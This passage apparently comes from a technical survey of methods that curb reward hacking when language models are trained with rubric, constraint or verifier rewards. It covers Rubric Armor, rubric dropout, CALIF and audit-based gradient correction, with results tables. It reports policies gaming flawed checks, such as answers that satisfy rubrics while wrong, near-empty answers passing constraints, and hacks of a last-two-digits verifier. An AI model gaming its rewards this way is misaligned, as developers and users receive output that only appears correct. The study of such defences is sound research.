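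*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds missing qualities to a rubric before training by testing it with flawed answers. A language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious fault, such as naming Paris as the capital of France but placing it in Asia. If a quality judge confirms the fault, a repair agent revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if it lowers the faulty answer's reward and a reviewer approves the new criteria. After up to seven rounds, the better of two answers scored higher under the repaired rubrics 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% under rubrics written in one go. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics scored best in 13 of 15 settings. However, the same model served as attacker, quality judge, repair agent and reviewer, so the repaired rubrics may still miss faults that this model doesn't detect.

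A developer who adds a quality to the reward needs a new, independent measure of it, as an experiment by Yoon and colleagues shows. They gave policies a bonus for answers that a judge rated highly, and used the same judging prompt in their evaluation. For Tülu 3, a policy trained with this bonus scored 5.43 for quality, while one trained with CALIF, a repair that uses no judge, scored 5.23. A developer who looked only at judged quality would have chosen the policy with the bonus, even though the CALIF policy did better on all ten other measures. The policy with the bonus also scored slightly below the untrained model on all three measures from one outside benchmark.

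A repair changes what training optimises, so it can create new problems. Three questions help to assess a repair. Did the researchers measure the outcome with something the repair didn't optimise? Did the policy keep the gain in the original reward? Did other qualities change?

### Rubric dropout

Yang and colleagues tested rubric dropout in their medical and science runs. This method leaves a random part of the rubric out of the reward at each training step. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same criteria so that their scores are comparable. At least three criteria remain, and evaluation uses the full rubric. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

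Randomly dropping criteria is meant to make exploiting any single one less reliable. Suppose answer A leads its group by 0.2 because of one criterion, and answer B leads by 0.2 because of ten criteria worth 0.02 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, A's lead is either 0.2 or 0, while B's usually stays close to 0.1. The training signal is therefore steadier for answers that are better in many ways. The researchers offer this as an intuition and haven't established that it explains their results.

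The table shows their science runs with the 8B model.

| | Ordinary training | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best gold score | 67.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Average gold score, steps 400–600 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Fall from peak by step 600 | 21.5 | 18.0 | 16.4 |
| Average training reward, steps 400–600 | 94.8 | 96.3 | 95.7 |

The gains on medical prompts were smaller, at 1.0 and 2.0 points. All the runs still declined from their peaks, so dropout slowed the damage but didn't prevent it. When the researchers extended the ordinary runs and the 50% runs to two full passes through the data, the 50% runs stayed ahead.

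The researchers compared averages over a fixed late window because the best checkpoints scored nearly the same. In the medical runs, the peaks for every dropout rate were between 30.6% and 31.5%, and the peak for ordinary training was 31.2%, so comparing peaks would have missed the benefit. Comparing the last checkpoints would have been unfair to longer runs because hacking grows with training. The window covers the same steps in almost every run, and averaging about 11 evaluations reduces noise.

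But the window only shows how well each method withstands training past the peak, which matters if nobody can tell when to stop. A developer who has a gold score can instead keep the untreated checkpoint from around step 200. That checkpoint scored 67.5, about 10 points above the treated policies' late averages, and that difference is too large to be explained by a lucky peak.

The outcome measure was largely independent, since the gold judge and the test rubrics played no part in training. The policies also kept their training reward, at least on the training prompts. Among other qualities, with half the rubric dropped, the share of criteria met rose from 41.9% to 55.9% for comparing ideas and from 52.4% to 64.8% for limitations. The share for citations stayed at 0.5% or below in all three runs. These breakdowns can't reveal harm to a quality that the test rubrics also omit, and almost every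 setting had only one run.

### Calibrated likelihood

CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following) addresses answers that meet a constraint but ignore the request. Yoon and colleagues use the likelihood measure described earlier, the probability of an answer under the starting policy when the prompt leaves out the constraint. For each prompt, the acceptable range again runs from the likelihood of the answer the starting policy gives with the constraint to the likelihood of the answer it gives without it.

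An answer below the range earns only the ordinary reward for meeting constraints. An answer inside the range also earns a bonus of 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint. An answer above the range earns nothing, which discourages the repetition that appeared when the researchers rewarded likelihood directly. For example, if the range runs from −1.9 to −1.1 and three answers meet every constraint, an answer at −4.0 earns 1.0, one at −1.5 earns 1.1, and one at −0.6 earns 0. Even this small bonus can have a strong effect because GRPO rescales rewards within each group.

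| Average over five model settings | Constraint satisfaction (0–100) | Judged quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Plain constraint reward | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

Keeping quality at its starting level with CALIF therefore meant losing more than half of the constraint gain. Some of that loss mattered little to users, because the plain reward's gain included near-empty answers that happened to pass the check. On prompts where training turned a failure into a pass, quality fell by 0.28 points with CALIF, compared with 2.05 with the plain reward.

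A KL penalty strong enough to protect quality left Qwen3-1.7B with almost no constraint gain (a score of 23.0, compared with 28.8 for CALIF).

CALIF's reward didn't use the quality judge, and the policies trained with it also beat their starting versions in 40 of 45 comparisons on three other benchmarks, compared with 14 for the plain reward. A judge's preference for long answers is also less of a concern than with the plain reward. With CALIF, Qwen3-1.7B's average answer grew only from 485 to 550 tokens. Factual accuracy still has to be checked separately, because the likelihood bonus doesn't distinguish fluent false statements from true ones.

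### Projected audit correction

Moya and colleagues showed that the training record alone can't separate correct answers from hacks. Their repair supplies the missing information through audits, which label some of the accepted answers as correct or incorrect. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Calculate the ordinary GRPO update.
2. Use the audited hacks to estimate which change to the policy's parameters would make hacks more common. If the audits cover a random quarter of accepted answers, each audited hack counts four times.
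3. Remove the part of this change that would affect the overall acceptance rate.
4. Subtract what remains from the ordinary update.

Every accepted answer is either correct or a hack. If the correction makes hacks rarer without changing the acceptance rate, it must make correct answers more common by the same amount. This holds exactly only for very small steps with exact estimates.

The researchers tested the method on the digit-replacement task described earlier, in which the verifier checks only the last two digits. They used five random seeds and measured the results on test prompts.

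| Training | Accepted by the verifier | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Plain GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Projected correction, all accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| Correction without step 3, all audited | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Correction without step 3, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% |

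Auditing a quarter of accepted answers used an average of 72 labels per run, compared with 293 for full auditing. Step 3 sped up progress but didn't improve the final result, so most of the benefit came from the labels. After five rounds with full auditing, 85.0% of answers to a separate set of prompts were correct with step 3 and 65.6% without it. A developer who has such labels could also put them directly into the reward, which would be a fairer baseline for this method than plain GRPO.

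The policy kept its reward gain, but the outcome measure wasn't independent of the repair because the audits and the final test used the same definition of correctness, though on different prompts. That is reasonable for this task because a program can check the whole final answer. In medicine, a policy could learn to exploit the auditors' mistakes, so the final test would need different experts. The correctness score also ignored the intermediate steps that the prompt asked for, so it can't show whether those got worse.

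### Testing a repair on the real task

To test a repair, the developer trains from the same starting policy with and without it, using the same prompts and several random seeds. The developer should also compare the repaired policy with the best checkpoint from the run without the repair, since stopping early is often the easiest alternative. Repeated runs matter because a benefit can disappear, as it did when Yang and colleagues repeated one medical setting.

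After a failed release test, a repaired policy needs to be tested on new sealed prompts, because the developer has already learned from the old ones. If it fails too, or there are too few prompts to tell, the safe choice is to keep the model users already have.
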